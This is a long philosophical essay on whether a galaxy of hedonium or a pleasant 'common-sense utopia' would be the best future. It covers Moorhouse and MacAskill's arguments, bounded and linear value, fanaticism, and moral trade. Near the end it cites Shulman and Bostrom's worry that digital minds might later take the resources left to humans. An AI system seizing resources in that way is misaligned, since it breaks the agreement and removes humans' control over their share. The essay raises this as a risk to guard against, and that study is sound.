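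Several readers replied that Yudkowsky must value discovery because it makes him happy, but this doesn't fit what he says about other cases. He would refuse to enter a perfect simulation even if he could take a pill to forget having entered it, so he can't be trying to avoid the unhappiness of knowing he is in one. A hedonist might say that people can sincerely want things that are bad for them, so Yudkowsky's wants don't settle what his wellbeing consists in. That is true, but a hedonist who wants to fill a galaxy with bliss also assumes that only wellbeing is worth producing, and Yudkowsky's examples give some reason to doubt that too.

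Not everyone shares his reaction to the pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53% when Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. So about half were willing to have feelings that didn't fit the events in their lives, as long as the events were real.

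### Minds that never meet

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* explains why a hedonist isn't entitled to assume that a galaxy full of happy simulated minds would have them in each other's company, as people who like the idea often imagine. It might take fewer resources to simulate one man hearing his girlfriend accept his proposal, and to replay that moment for ever without the relationship that led up to it. The most efficient pleasure to simulate might be that of an excitable butterfly drinking nectar.

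Company costs extra. The essay compares simulated minds to players in the online game World of Warcraft. A hundred players who never meet need only one connection each to the server, but a hundred who all interact also have to keep track of each other, and there are 4,950 pairs of them. Simulated minds that interact would similarly need representations of one another, which are a great deal more complicated than representations of trees and rocks. Suppose that an isolated mind costs 1 unit to run, and that it costs another 0.01 for each companion it has to represent. In a group of 100, each mind then costs

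1 + (99 × 0.01) = 1.99,

and the galaxy can hold only about half as many minds. A hedonist should pay for company only if it nearly doubles the pleasure of each mind. The essay doubts that it would add any, since engineers could presumably make a solitary mind as happy as they liked.

One commenter, a hedonistic utilitarian, expects the best galaxy to contain large, interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences rather than a lot of butterflies. The commenter guesses that the pleasure a mind can feel grows faster than the computing resources it uses, so that doubling the resources would more than double the pleasure. The case for potatium rests on the opposite assumption, that each additional unit of pleasure in a mind takes more resources than the last.

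The essay's answer holds whichever option is most efficient. Someone who says that GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits that we shouldn't maximise it if it no longer correlated with people's welfare, doesn't really believe that. Similarly, a hedonist who would reject the butterflies if they were the most efficient option must care about something besides pleasure. The argument seems right, but it doesn't apply to a hedonist who would accept the butterflies. The essay can only say that this view is conceivable but absurd.

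A middle position is that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. The essay accepts that this would avoid the objection but raises two problems. Defenders of this view have to explain what being part of a life adds if pleasure is the only good, and they may have to say that the pleasures of some animals don't count.

### Whether a second copy adds anything

Even if the machines' experiences were as rich as that commenter hopes, the machines would all be identical, and Moorhouse and MacAskill include this among the ways a future could lose almost all its value. One way to value diversity is to count each further copy of a life as adding half as much value as the one before. If the first copy adds 1, no number of copies is worth more than 2, so five different lives worth 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total, are better than a galaxy of copies.

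On a linear view, the best outcome repeats the most efficient arrangement of matter as often as possible. But Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open how big that arrangement is. It could be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet that lasts for an epoch. Someone with a linear view could therefore want a planet with billions of different people, repeated throughout the galaxy, and value diversity within each planet but not between planets.

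Hedonists also have a debunking account of the wish for diversity. A LessWrong post, *hedonium is ai alignment*, calls the mistake "value conflation". A man who has only ever seen one-dollar bills will choose the larger of two piles, even if the smaller one is made of hundreds, because larger piles have always been worth more in his experience. Variety has likewise always gone with enjoyment. The post compares ten seconds on a beach with five seconds on the beach followed by five at a waterfall, with every second equally enjoyable. Many people prefer the change of scene. The post suggests that they are imagining extra enjoyment from the change, although the example already includes that enjoyment. It concludes that a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss is better than a happy, stable middle-class life.

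This argument is quite persuasive about variety within one life, where someone could get bored, but less so about diversity across a galaxy. No machine would notice that the others were the same, so a person can object to the copies without imagining that anyone is bored.

The post also tries to prove that variety can't matter in itself. It argues that a complete list of the experiences in an outcome fully describes the outcome, and that any value that depended on how experiences are combined would have to come from something outside the list. But that list already determines how many different kinds of experience there are, so a person can accept that only experiences matter and still care about the number of kinds.

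### Armstrong's semantic problem

So far we have assumed that the machines would really feel bliss. In *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), Stuart Armstrong doubts that a very simple machine could. He imagines a program that keeps a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. The counter's label evidently doesn't make anything happy, because if the words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings in English, the same program would be reporting ultimate suffering, although nothing inside it had changed.

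Armstrong thinks that a mind's symbols get their meaning from corresponding to the world around it, even if that world is virtual. He compares Napoleon at Waterloo with a Napoleon in a virtual battle, and with a brain that forms by chance and happens to have the same thoughts. The virtual Napoleon can predict what will happen in his battle and find out whether he was right. The accidental brain's thoughts match nothing around it, so Armstrong denies that it understands anything.

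Hedonium is more complicated than it first seems. If the bliss includes a happy memory, the program has to store and retrieve plenty of memories, because otherwise its symbol for memory wouldn't mean memory. If the bliss includes an expectation of more happiness, the mind must be capable of surprise. But a program that runs identically every time has expectations that always come true or never do, and Armstrong thinks these are hardly expectations at all.

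Copying adds to the difficulty, because running the same mind a trillion times might be no different from running it once and playing a recording everywhere else. A mind that thinks of itself as free to explore would also be wrong if other copies took up all the space. Armstrong ends by replacing the simple program with extremely happy agents that vary, make choices and interact. He says he probably wouldn't object to a universe of these, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for it.

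The argument is strongest where the bliss is about something, like a memory or a hope, but it is not clear that all pleasure is. Pearce remarks that orgasmic bliss has no intentional object, meaning that it isn't about anything. A mouse presumably enjoys its food without much of a concept of expectation. If some pleasure refers to nothing, it doesn't need symbols with the right meanings, so the semantic problem doesn't arise for it.

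Even if Armstrong is right about every kind of pleasure, a hedonist could respond by looking for the simplest mind that really is happy and making as many such minds as possible. The galaxy would contain less pleasure than the hedonist had hoped, and perhaps more variety, but the hedonist would value that variety only as a means to pleasure.

### Gradients of bliss

Pearce observes that people rarely complain about ecstasy lasting too long, which is meant to show that critics of hedonium are judging it from the outside. He asks whether anyone would, or should, want such a state to stop if it were available indefinitely and were orders of magnitude more intense than anything we know. If the critics would change their minds as soon as they felt it, perhaps we should discount their present objections.

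Some evidence points the other way. A commenter on the essay about hedonic utilitarians had learned to enter the jhanas, meditative states that can include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure became boring, though no less intense, and the commenter felt tempted to do something less pleasurable that had no later benefit. A hedonist could call this weakness of will, or could say that boredom is a flaw that engineers would remove. They probably could, but then it would be weak evidence that the bliss was good if the machines never asked for it to stop, since engineers might also build a mind that never wanted to stop counting grains of sand.

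Pearce's own ideal is a life of gradients of bliss. If human feeling now runs from −10 to 10, biotechnology could raise the range to between 80 and 100. When something went wrong, a person's mood would fall from 100 to 80, still far better than the best moment of anyone alive today. The fall matters because, in Pearce's view, intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. A brain that stimulates its own pleasure centres gets the same reward whatever happens, so it can't tell a good idea from a bad one. Pearce also expects evolution to work against beings prone to continuous orgasm, whereas beings with gradients could flourish indefinitely and look after the universe. Intuitively, beings with gradients would also seem to keep most of their memories, values and preferences. Pearce thinks this is why some people find the prospect attractive, while utilitronium appeals only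 to a rare sort of "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity.

An objective-list theorist should have few objections to a galaxy like this, because its inhabitants can have friends, projects and knowledge, and their frustrations are merely milder forms of bliss. A strict hedonist will still think it wasteful. If the inhabitants' moods average 90 and a happiness machine stays at 100, varying moods reduce pleasure by only a tenth. But the inhabitants also need complete, intelligent minds, and if those take 100 times the resources of a happiness machine, the galaxy produces less than 1% of the pleasure it could. Pearce's argument is a good reason to have some intelligent minds to run things, but it doesn't explain why matter that isn't needed for that should be intelligent too. His compromise of surrounding the inhabited region with utilitronium suggests that he sees this.

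### Which experience to copy

A civilisation that decided to build the machines would still have to choose a design. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who have come to accept classical utilitarianism. To agree on what to build, they would also have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Even if they shared a computational theory of mind, on which the right computations are enough for experience, they could still disagree about which experiences are best, since computers could presumably support a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had.

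*Hedonic Utilitarianism*, an essay critical of the theory, imagines a factory that keeps mouse brains blissful in jars. One utilitarian might favour these mice, while another might favour vast interconnected minds. If the second thinks that a vast mind contains 100 times as much pleasure as the mice that the same resources would support, they would consider a galaxy of mouse brains 99% wasted. The first may think the same of a galaxy of vast minds. Although both want to maximise pleasure, as much value could be at stake in their disagreement as in the one between hedonists and list theorists.

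Moorhouse and MacAskill think that agreement is especially unlikely if moral antirealism is true and there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. On the version they discuss, the best outcome for each person is roughly the one that person would prefer after ideal reflection. No experience is then objectively better than another. Shared human preferences might help, but they give little guidance about experiences so unlike our own. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare hoping for agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The two utilitarians could still disagree after correcting every factual mistake and inconsistency. They might also reflect differently, for example because one trusts intuitions about cases and the other prefers simple theories.

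*hedonium is ai alignment* also takes an antirealist view, but expects people to converge on hedonium once they stop conflating values. It defines how good a moment is by how much you would prefer to live it again. But if two people would rank the moments differently, this definition gives them different best moments, and so different kinds of hedonium. The post gives no reason to expect their rankings to match.

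If there are objective moral facts, the two utilitarians have something to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in meta-ethical hedonism, the view that goodness is a property of experiences and that we are directly aware of it, so having a good experience inclines us to believe it is good. People could then compare experiences by having them. But the best experiences may be too alien for people to have, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Even if people learned which experiences were best, they might have little desire to produce them, particularly ones they could never have themselves.

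## How far a pleasant utopia falls short of the best possible future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future most of us would gladly settle for, which they call common-sense utopia, would probably contain only a small fraction of the value humanity could achieve. In this future, a hundred billion people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think almost any future in which nobody tries hard to bring about what is best would fall similarly short.

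### Measuring a future by gambles

To make "a small fraction" precise, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future has value *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A future is mostly great if its value is at least 0.5, and near-best, or a eutopia, if its value is at least 0.9.

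Common-sense utopia doesn't obviously score badly on this scale. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay for the EA Forum, compares it with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The intuitions of MacAskill and Moorhouse (who posts as finm) strongly favour the utopia, which would put its value well above 0.1. They conclude that these intuitions are mistaken, so they need a good argument.

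A future with a low score can still contain real joy and freedom. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where readers of the essay put questions to Moorhouse, he points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the world today.

Both ends of the scale have problems. OscarD, a commenter on the summary, observed that humanity might die out violently tomorrow or fade away after a billion pleasant years, and these can't both be worth exactly 0. MacAskill agreed that the definition should at least have specified near-term extinction. OscarD also wondered whether most of the possible value lies in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the point that counts as 1. If so, common-sense utopia would fall even further short of the best possible future than its score indicates. The scale also works only if any two futures can be compared,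 which Moorhouse and MacAskill admit is a substantial assumption.

The size of the shortfall affects what altruists should work on. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future is worth 0.1 if it does. Removing all risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Raising the value of the futures in which we survive from 0.1 to 1 would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. If survival would probably lead to common-sense utopia, and that utopia were worth 0.95, survival would matter far more.

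### How one flaw could spoil a utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by noting that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave moral flaws, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today, factory farms give tens of billions of animals miserable lives every year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists all think a catastrophe is happening now, though they would describe it differently.

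A rich and free society could make similar mistakes. It might own digital minds as people now own software, and these minds might be much worse off than they could have been even if none of them suffered. Giving them the vote could also be a mistake. Digital minds could soon outnumber humans and control how society is run, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. A society might also care too little about later generations. If it discounted value by 2% a year, it would accept losing half a unit of value every year from 2300 onwards to gain one extra unit in 2100, because all the later losses together would count for less than half a unit in 2100. Over a million years, the society would give up about half a million units to gain one.

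The inhabitants of a pleasant utopia might never notice that it falls short of the best possible future. Few people today feel that the world is worse for having eight billion people rather than eighty billion, and people who can edit their own preferences could make themselves content with almost anything. Dissatisfaction therefore may not push society towards the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to estimate how much value a single mistake destroys.

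The model starts from their idea that factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity multiply. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and they are all independent. The average of each factor is 1/2, so with five factors the average value is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

A future at the 75th centile is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th centile is worth 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the effect of one low score with six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

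The essay describes the 99.9th centile as the best feasible future here, but the official definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. If we rescale so that 0.64 becomes 1, the average future is worth 5% of a best feasible one, and only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great. These figures depend heavily on two assumptions, which we can vary while keeping five factors with the same range.

| How the factors combine | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Futures that are mostly great |
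|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, always equal to one another | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 55% | 62% |

The biggest difference comes from multiplying instead of averaging. To support multiplying, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person is one problem away from the best life anyone has today, but their wellbeing might be much closer to an ordinary person's. That seems right about depression, which spoils almost everything else in a life, but it is less plausible for other factors. Someone with no ear for music misses something valuable, but the rest of their life keeps its value. A society that got diversity badly wrong might be more like that person than the one with depression, in which case the model's estimate of the loss would be too high.

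The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get population ethics right too. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, MacAskill notes that if the factors rise and fall together, the expected value of the future can be much higher, even if no single factor improves on average. He draws the awkward conclusion that it can be better for one decision-maker to settle every major question than for many people to settle one each, though he gives several reasons against seeking such power. The second row of the table supports his claim about correlation. But even with perfect correlation, 87% of futures fall below the mostly-great threshold, so this objection only weakens the argument.

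In a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, Shulman drew a different lesson from the model. If value is this fragile, he argued, fixing one factor still leaves the others wrong, and only moves the future from perhaps a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. He thinks there is more to gain in worlds where things tend to go right, by preventing whatever might disrupt them. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. Shulman is right if there are a hundred, but may not be if there are five, because society could already have got four of them right.

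Critics also object that the model has no room for futures worse than extinction. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, yet a civilisation might spread suffering animals to other planets or torture digital minds. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the essay leaves such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that he considers them neither negligible nor very unlikely. If one of the five factors ran from −1 to 1, measuring whether the typical experience is bad or good, the average future would be worth 0 and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. Improving another factor on its own could then do harm, since doubling the scale of a bad future makes it twice as bad. The objection supports the claim that most futures fall far short, but undermines the suggestion that any improvement in a factor is good.

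### Why linear views are hard to satisfy

The model only illustrates how value might be fragile, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how easily each of the main kinds of moral view can be satisfied. A view is easygoing if a wide range of likely futures would be mostly great according to it, and fussy if very few would be, say less than 1%. They consider only futures in which no one tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, to keep this question separate from whether people will aim at the good.

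If value is linear in resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the available resources. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left every other galaxy empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia would achieve far less, because it occupies about one star out of the 10²² within reach. This part of the argument is hard to dispute once value is assumed to be linear.

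Moorhouse and MacAskill add that spreading widely isn't enough, because some uses of resources are much better than others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, and they think the same is true of the value produced per unit of resources. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic fit might be worth ten years of life. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

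Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect that the two writers were exaggerating. A more serious problem is that this evidence concerns how good experiences are, while the argument depends on how much good they provide for the resources they use. The case for potatium shows how these can differ. In the earlier example, the best level of pleasure on each planet was 2, but any level between about 0.5 and 7.5 produces at least half as much pleasure per unit of resources as the best level does. Engineers could therefore miss the best intensity by a wide margin and still reach a mostly-great future.

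If hedonism is true, a universe of happy humans, who use most of their energy for things other than pleasure, could easily produce less than a thousandth of the value that the same resources allow. A list theorist with a linear view should expect a similar gap, unless ordinary human life happens to be close to the most efficient way to produce friendship and knowledge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that we need only be uncertain whether the distribution is fat-tailed, because the expected distribution will then be fat-tailed. I think this step proves less than it seems to.

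Suppose an ordinary use of resources yields 1 unit of value, and the best use yields either 2 or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected yield of the best use is 501, so the ordinary use looks nearly worthless by comparison, even though it has a 50% chance of achieving half of what is possible.

### The fanaticism objection

Linear views have a consequence that many people find unacceptable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Since a near-best future is worth at least 0.9, the gamble is worth at least

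0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009.

Common-sense utopia is worth at most about 10⁻²² of the best possible future, even if it makes perfect use of its one star. On a linear view, the gamble is almost 10¹⁷ times as good, although it has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Even a perfect society that filled the whole Milky Way would be worth only 1/180,000 as much as the gamble.

A defender of linear views can reply that the better gamble isn't necessarily the right one to take. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but they think there is something wrong with even regarding the gamble as better. That seems fair, since they object to the ranking itself.

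Another defence is that our intuitions can't cope with such large numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention evidence that the amount people will pay for a charitable project often depends little on its scale. If we can't feel the difference between a thousand lives and a million, we can hardly feel the difference between one star and 10²². This gives us some reason to distrust the intuition, but part of it probably comes from the near-certainty of extinction, which most people understand well enough.

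The linear view also permits much worse gambles. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill observes that on the total view, a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, as long as the remaining 0.00001% chance leads to something good enough. The intuition against this gamble is much harder to blame on a failure to appreciate large numbers, because the suffering is vast too.

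Bounded views rule out gambles that depend on limitless value, but they require extreme caution. Suppose *g* galaxies are worth 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), as in the earlier example. A thousand galaxies are then worth 99.9, so it would be wrong to accept even a 0.2% risk of extinction to settle all 20 billion. Some people will find this sensible, but others will think it absurd to give up a future 20 million times as large to avoid such a small risk. The fanaticism objection is therefore a good reason to doubt linear views but not enough to refute them.

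### Which bounded views are easy to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that bounded views are usually not easygoing, even though one might expect a small civilisation to come close to the limit. The first reason is that the universe is probably very large. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and distant aliens have already filled a trillion galaxies with flourishing lives. By the formula above, the last of our 20 billion galaxies would add 96% as much value as the first. The curve flattens eventually, but our galaxies cover such a short stretch of it that the stretch is almost straight. Anyone who holds this view should therefore judge our future much as a linear theorist would.

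To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. It also has to be low enough for us to get near it, because otherwise value is again almost linear over the range we can affect. But a limit on the difference we make leads to strange choices. Suppose a fair coin determines whether aliens have filled ten galaxies or none. Plan A adds ten galaxies either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if the aliens have filled none and nothing if they have filled ten, so the universe ends up with 21 or 10. Plan B seems clearly better, since both plans give an even chance of 10 galaxies, but the other outcome is 21 under plan B and 20 under plan A. Yet if we apply the formula only to what humanity adds, plan A scores 90.9 and plan B only 47.7, so the view violates stochastic dominance.

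Someone who accepts this must still decide how to combine good things with bad. They can treat them separately, applying the limit to the total good and the total bad before subtracting, or jointly, subtracting first and applying the limit to the difference. Suppose *n* stars' worth of good has a value of *n*/(*n* + 1), and *n* stars' worth of bad has a value of −*n*/(*n* + 1). One star of common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great.

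| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| One good star | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Five good stars | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten good stars and one bad | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| 10²² stars, all good except one | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| A million good galaxies, a million bad ones and one extra good star | almost 0 | 0.5 |

If we count good and bad things separately, a single bad star among 10²² destroys half the value of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the whole world spending a tiny fraction of a cent on bad things. With global wealth of $400 trillion, that would be about four millionths of a cent. If bad things count for more than good ones, or if their disvalue has no limit, even less is enough to do the same damage. The good things such a view requires are easy to achieve, but it also requires a future with essentially nothing bad in it.

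Another reason OscarD finds separate counting implausible is that its units are unclear. If we count moments, every headache in common-sense utopia counts as bad, but if we count whole lives, a happy person's life counts as good, headaches included. The two methods could give very different results for the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate counting is the more natural approach, but they would need to specify the units before anyone could apply it.

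Of these options, only joint counting is easygoing. It allows a future to contain a good deal of suffering and still be mostly great, as long as the good exceeds the bad by enough. The last row of the table shows Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection. A million galaxies of flourishing and a million of misery cancel out, so the future is no better than extinction, but adding one pleasant star makes it mostly great. It is hard to believe that such a small addition could matter so much when a million galaxies of misery remain.

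OscarD suggested avoiding this problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One extra star hardly changes either number, so it can't decide the comparison. MacAskill agreed, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed this kind of variable-value view. But he thinks it shares the other defects of joint counting. It still has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and it probably makes near-term extinction look attractive.

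The problem about extinction arises because the value of good futures is limited, while there may be no limit to how bad a future can be. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a chance of more than one in 10,000 of the worst outweighs an almost certain best. A person with this view should probably prefer that humanity die out soon, unless aliens would then settle our part of the universe and do worse. Limiting how bad a future can be avoids this conclusion, but then more suffering makes almost no difference in a world already close to the lower limit. It would be worth risking an enormous amount of extra suffering there for a modest chance of compensating for the suffering that already exists.

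These objections are serious, but they don't show that the easygoing view is false, since every view in this area has consequences that are hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument works best as a challenge to anyone who feels sure that common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible. That person has to accept a low limit on the difference humanity makes, count good and bad jointly, and accept the consequences of doing so.

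MacAskill has since proposed his own bounded view. On Forethought's Saturation View, each experience adds value to its own small region of the space of possible experiences, and further experiences of the same kind eventually add less and less. A universe of identical hedonium would leave most of that space empty. Because the space is limited, total value is too, so some guaranteed goods are always worth more than a tiny chance of a vast reward. But a hundred billion people might fill so little of the space that a 0.001% chance of filling nearly all of it would still be better. The view therefore limits fanaticism but may still favor Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble over common-sense utopia. MacAskill concedes that it also has implications in very bad worlds that are hard to accept.

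### Being unsure which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views, so Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what someone should think who gives equal credence to three of them. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit. On the second, it has both, and on the third it has only an upper limit. They assign the following illustrative values.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
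|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest approach is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then comes out at

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533.

By Moorhouse and MacAskill's own numbers, common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a 53.3% chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. They put the break-even chance at 54%, which is slightly too high. Either way, common-sense utopia would only just count as mostly great.

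The average means little unless the three columns use the same units. When we write 0 for extinction and 1 for the best feasible future in every column, we assume that the difference in value between the two is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice arbitrary and give a reason to reject it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, the best feasible future became correspondingly better. But if its value must always be 1, the value of helping a fixed number of people shrinks to less than a billionth of what it was. Anyone using this method would have had to almost ignore the unbounded view in everyday decisions because the universe turned out to be larger.

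We can instead compare the views in pairs. Someone with the unbounded view and someone who accepts only an upper limit both count suffering without limit, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. To make the table reflect this, we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their columns can stay as they are. The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average is only 0.026% of the average for the best feasible future. Depending on how we compare them, the same three views, held with the same confidence, imply that common-sense utopia achieves either half of the possible value or almost none of it.

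The method also affects what we should do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the values in the earlier table give these averages. Each row uses its own units, so values can only be compared within a row.

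| What the views agree about | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.27 | 0.33 | Upside |
| Whatever each pair of views has in common | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

Under the first method, the 10% chance of dystopia determines the result, because dystopia is 10,000 times as bad as eutopia is good on the third view. The upside-focused option would rank higher only if that chance were below about one in 20,000. Under the pairwise method, it would rank higher even if dystopia replaced extinction completely and had a 30% chance.

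Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider variance normalisation, which rescales the views so that each has the same spread of values over a fixed range of possible outcomes. This is meant to keep any view from dominating merely because its numbers are bigger. Under their assumptions, the safety-focused option comes out only slightly better than the other.

They find variance normalisation and the pairwise method the most plausible. Under both methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. So when every option is at least as good as extinction, the unbounded view, which is the hardest to satisfy, has the most influence, and common-sense utopia again looks poor. MacAskill relied on this point in his exchange with Shulman. If good futures are easy to reach only because value has a low limit, that doesn't mean more is at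 stake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a reply in a note. Before learning anything about the world, someone with an unbounded view would want the most influence in worlds where vastly more value is possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If we divide influence between the views in advance, that person might use nearly all of their share in those worlds and have little say in ours. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such comparisons very difficult and don't draw a firm conclusion. That caution seems right, and it also applies to any precise figure for how far common-sense utopia falls short.

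Even if the target is very narrow, humanity might still hit it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. People might similarly come to agree on what is best and pursue it, or those who disagree might trade so that each gets most of what they want.

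## Dividing the universe between rival moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if very good futures are a narrow target, the most likely way to reach one is for people with different moral views to trade. They doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same view. But if even a small minority (at least one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today) came to hold the right view, it could bargain with everyone else for the resources it needs.

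Their main example is a division of the galaxies. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary moral views, on which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority keeps the Milky Way and turns it into a common-sense utopia. The utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy and use it for whatever they think best, which might be hedonium. Each group would then have a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

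### What each side gives up

Total utilitarians give up one part in 20 billion of their possible value by leaving the Milky Way to the majority, the same share as under Pearce's compromise. The majority's loss depends on how quickly value levels off on its view. If *n* stars of utopia are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), as in an earlier example, the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars provide all but about one part in 100 billion of the possible value. But if *g* galaxies are worth 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), the Milky Way is worth only 50 out of a possible 100, and the majority would need 99 galaxies to get 99% of the maximum. The utilitarians would still give up only about one part in 200 million of their possible value by leaving the majority those 99 galaxies.

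People with extreme views can often make this kind of concession. Total utilitarians want an extreme amount, but they have no special attachment to the Milky Way, which most other people care about more than all the other galaxies combined. However, someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for a single life of torture couldn't hand over the Milky Way without a guarantee about what would happen there.

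Bostrom favours almost the same division in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on choosing an AI's goals. He says that setting aside the Milky Way as a preserve would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, more than the 20 billion used here. He adds that if the morally best proposal has no chance of success, promoting a less demanding one might be morally better.

Bostrom defends the preserve by saying that the result is nearly as good "in fractional terms". In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström doubts that fractions matter. Excusing the loss of so much pleasure by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. This is a good objection to Bostrom's case, in which the AI could take everything, but utilitarians who have to trade don't have that option. If a deal raises their chance of getting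 the other galaxies from 1% to 99%, it increases expected pleasure in absolute terms, so they don't need to appeal to fractions.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose a similar compromise between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do. If these minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the outcome about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% would be astronomical wealth. For example, 0.01% of the accessible galaxies would be two million galaxies.

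Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement would be hard to maintain, because the digital minds might greatly outnumber humans and later decide to take the remaining 0.01%. One precaution would be to create digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the deal, but this raises the question of whether it is morally acceptable to design minds to consent.

### What happens without a deal

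In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that she will donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Both think the result is better than the default, meaning what would have happened without the trade, and either would have refused a deal they thought was worse than that.

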